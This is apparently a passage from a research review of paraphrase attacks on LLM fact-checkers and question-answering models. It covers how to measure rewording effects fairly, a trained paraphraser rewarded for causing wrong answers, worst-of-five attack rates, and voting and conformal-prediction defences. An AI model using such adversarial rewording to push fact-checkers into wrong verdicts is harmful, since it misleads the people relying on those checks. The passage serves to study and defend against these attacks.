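Suppose a checker correctly refutes 100 false claims. When a tester submits the same claims again, the checker gets 6 wrong, and when the tester submits reworded versions, it gets 14 wrong. The rewording then accounts for about 8 of the 14 errors.

The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same number of tries. A claim with an independent 5% chance of a wrong verdict in each run will get at least one wrong verdict in ten runs about 40% of the time, even if it is never reworded.

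The two rates must also count the same kind of change. The consistency figures from Ghafoor and colleagues include changes between "incorrect" and "not enough information", so it isn't valid to subtract them from a success rate that counts only full reversals. The figures also can't be used for another system, because they differ so much between models and even between prompts for the same model.

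One changed verdict on a single claim is weak evidence that the wording caused the change. Running each wording ten times gives better evidence. If the wording had no effect, a gap as large as nine refutations for the original and three for the reworded version would occur only about one time in fifty. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns and a published margin of error for models used as judges, and the same advice would suit attack studies.

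### One paraphrase against the worst of five

An honest user submits one wording and cares about the average result, while an attacker can try several and keep the one that works. Leite and colleagues' oracle attacker did this, but their blind attacker didn't. Wu, Ho and colleagues report results separately for each of seven kinds of rewrite, but not the share of claims whose verdict flipped under at least one of them.

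*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure, but for models answering short factual questions from memory, not for fact-checking. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the questions, rewarding it for keeping the meaning, varying the wording and causing wrong answers. They then measured how often one paraphrase caused a wrong answer, and how often at least one of five did, on questions that each target model had first answered correctly. A failure counted only if a language model judged that the paraphrase still asked the same question.

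The last column shows what five tries would achieve if each had the same independent chance of success.

| Model and dataset | One paraphrase | Any of five | Any of five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5, PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 35% |
| GPT-5, TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3, SimpleQuestions | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQuestions | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |

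DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-3B look equally fragile after one paraphrase, but very different after five. DeepSeek-V3 fails repeatedly on the same questions and had no failures on about half of the set across five paraphrases, while Qwen2.5-3B's failures are spread over nearly all of its questions. We therefore can't predict how much an attacker gains from extra tries from the average failure rate alone.

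The large rates for weak models partly reflect lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 21% of SimpleQuestions correctly before paraphrasing, and a lucky guess may easily be wrong the next time. Paraphrases can also turn wrong answers into right ones, which these rates leave out. In a separate test with up to eight paraphrases per question, Qwen3-8B answered 21.2% of the individual paraphrases correctly. It got every version right for 6.1% of questions and at least one version right for 38.3%.

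The trained paraphraser was not neutral, and even the untrained models in the comparison were instructed to make questions confusing. On TruthfulQA, with Qwen2.5-7B answering, one paraphrase from the 3-billion-parameter model caused an error on 30.3% of questions before training and 45.5% after. But DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reached 50.8% with instructions alone. A capable model can therefore cause as many errors as a small one that has learned from the target's mistakes, which complicates the fourth prediction, that guided search beats random change.

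### Combining answers over several paraphrases

If verdicts vary with the wording, a fact-checker could judge several paraphrases of a claim and combine the results. Bethany and colleagues instead simplified the claim first, so the verdict depends on a single wording.

Voting works well against random variation when the model is usually right, because it favours whichever answer is already more likely. If a model wrongly accepts a false claim in 5% of independent runs, a majority of five runs will accept it only about 0.1% of the time. But if a rewording raises that chance to 70%, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time.

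Majority voting seems to have a modest benefit on real claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model judge 300 AVeriTeC claims five times each. The wording of each claim stayed the same, and only the order of the evidence changed. A single verdict per claim was correct for 186 claims, and the majority of five verdicts was correct for 196.

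In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) combine probabilities instead of votes. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels designed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%.

1. For a claim x, a language model writes m paraphrases x′₁ to x′ₘ.
2. A small classifier reads the main model's internal activations for each paraphrase and gives every label y a probability P(y | x′ⱼ).
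3. The score of a label is its average improbability, S(x, y) = (1/m) Σ [1 − P(y | x′ⱼ)]. Other versions give more weight to paraphrases close to the original, or use only the worst score.
4. On a separate set of labelled examples, the method finds the cutoff that about 90% of the correct labels' scores stay below.
5. For a new claim, the answer is every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

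Users can read a set with one label as an ordinary verdict, and a set with both "true" and "false" as a sign that the system can't determine which is correct.

On five multiple-choice datasets, averaging over six versions of a question cut the number of labels that entered or left the set after a rewording by 16%, from 0.203 to 0.171 per question. Without the small classifier, averaging raised that number from 0.356 to 0.579, and the set contained the correct label for only 86% of reworded questions.

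Xin and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on FEVER claims, with "true" and "false" as the only labels. Nearly every set contained one label, so the coverage rate is effectively the accuracy. With a single wording and no small classifier, accuracy was 93.7% on the original claims and 90.5% after ordinary paraphrasing. This drop of about 3 points is close to the one Leite and colleagues found for plain paraphrases. The full method scored 94.0% and 91.2%, so it recovered very little of the loss. Averaging the main model's probabilities without the classifier gave 93.7% and 90.7%, so most of the small gain may come from the classifier rather than the paraphrases.

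The method is also slow. Generating and processing the paraphrases took 23 to 83 times as long as processing a single input. Its guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker's rewording. When only the new claims are reworded, the proof requires that paraphrasing a reworded claim produce the same range of sentences as paraphrasing the original. Ordinary polishing may come close to meeting this condition, but replacing "Kauai" with an obscure nickname probably doesn't, because all the paraphrases may keep the nickname.
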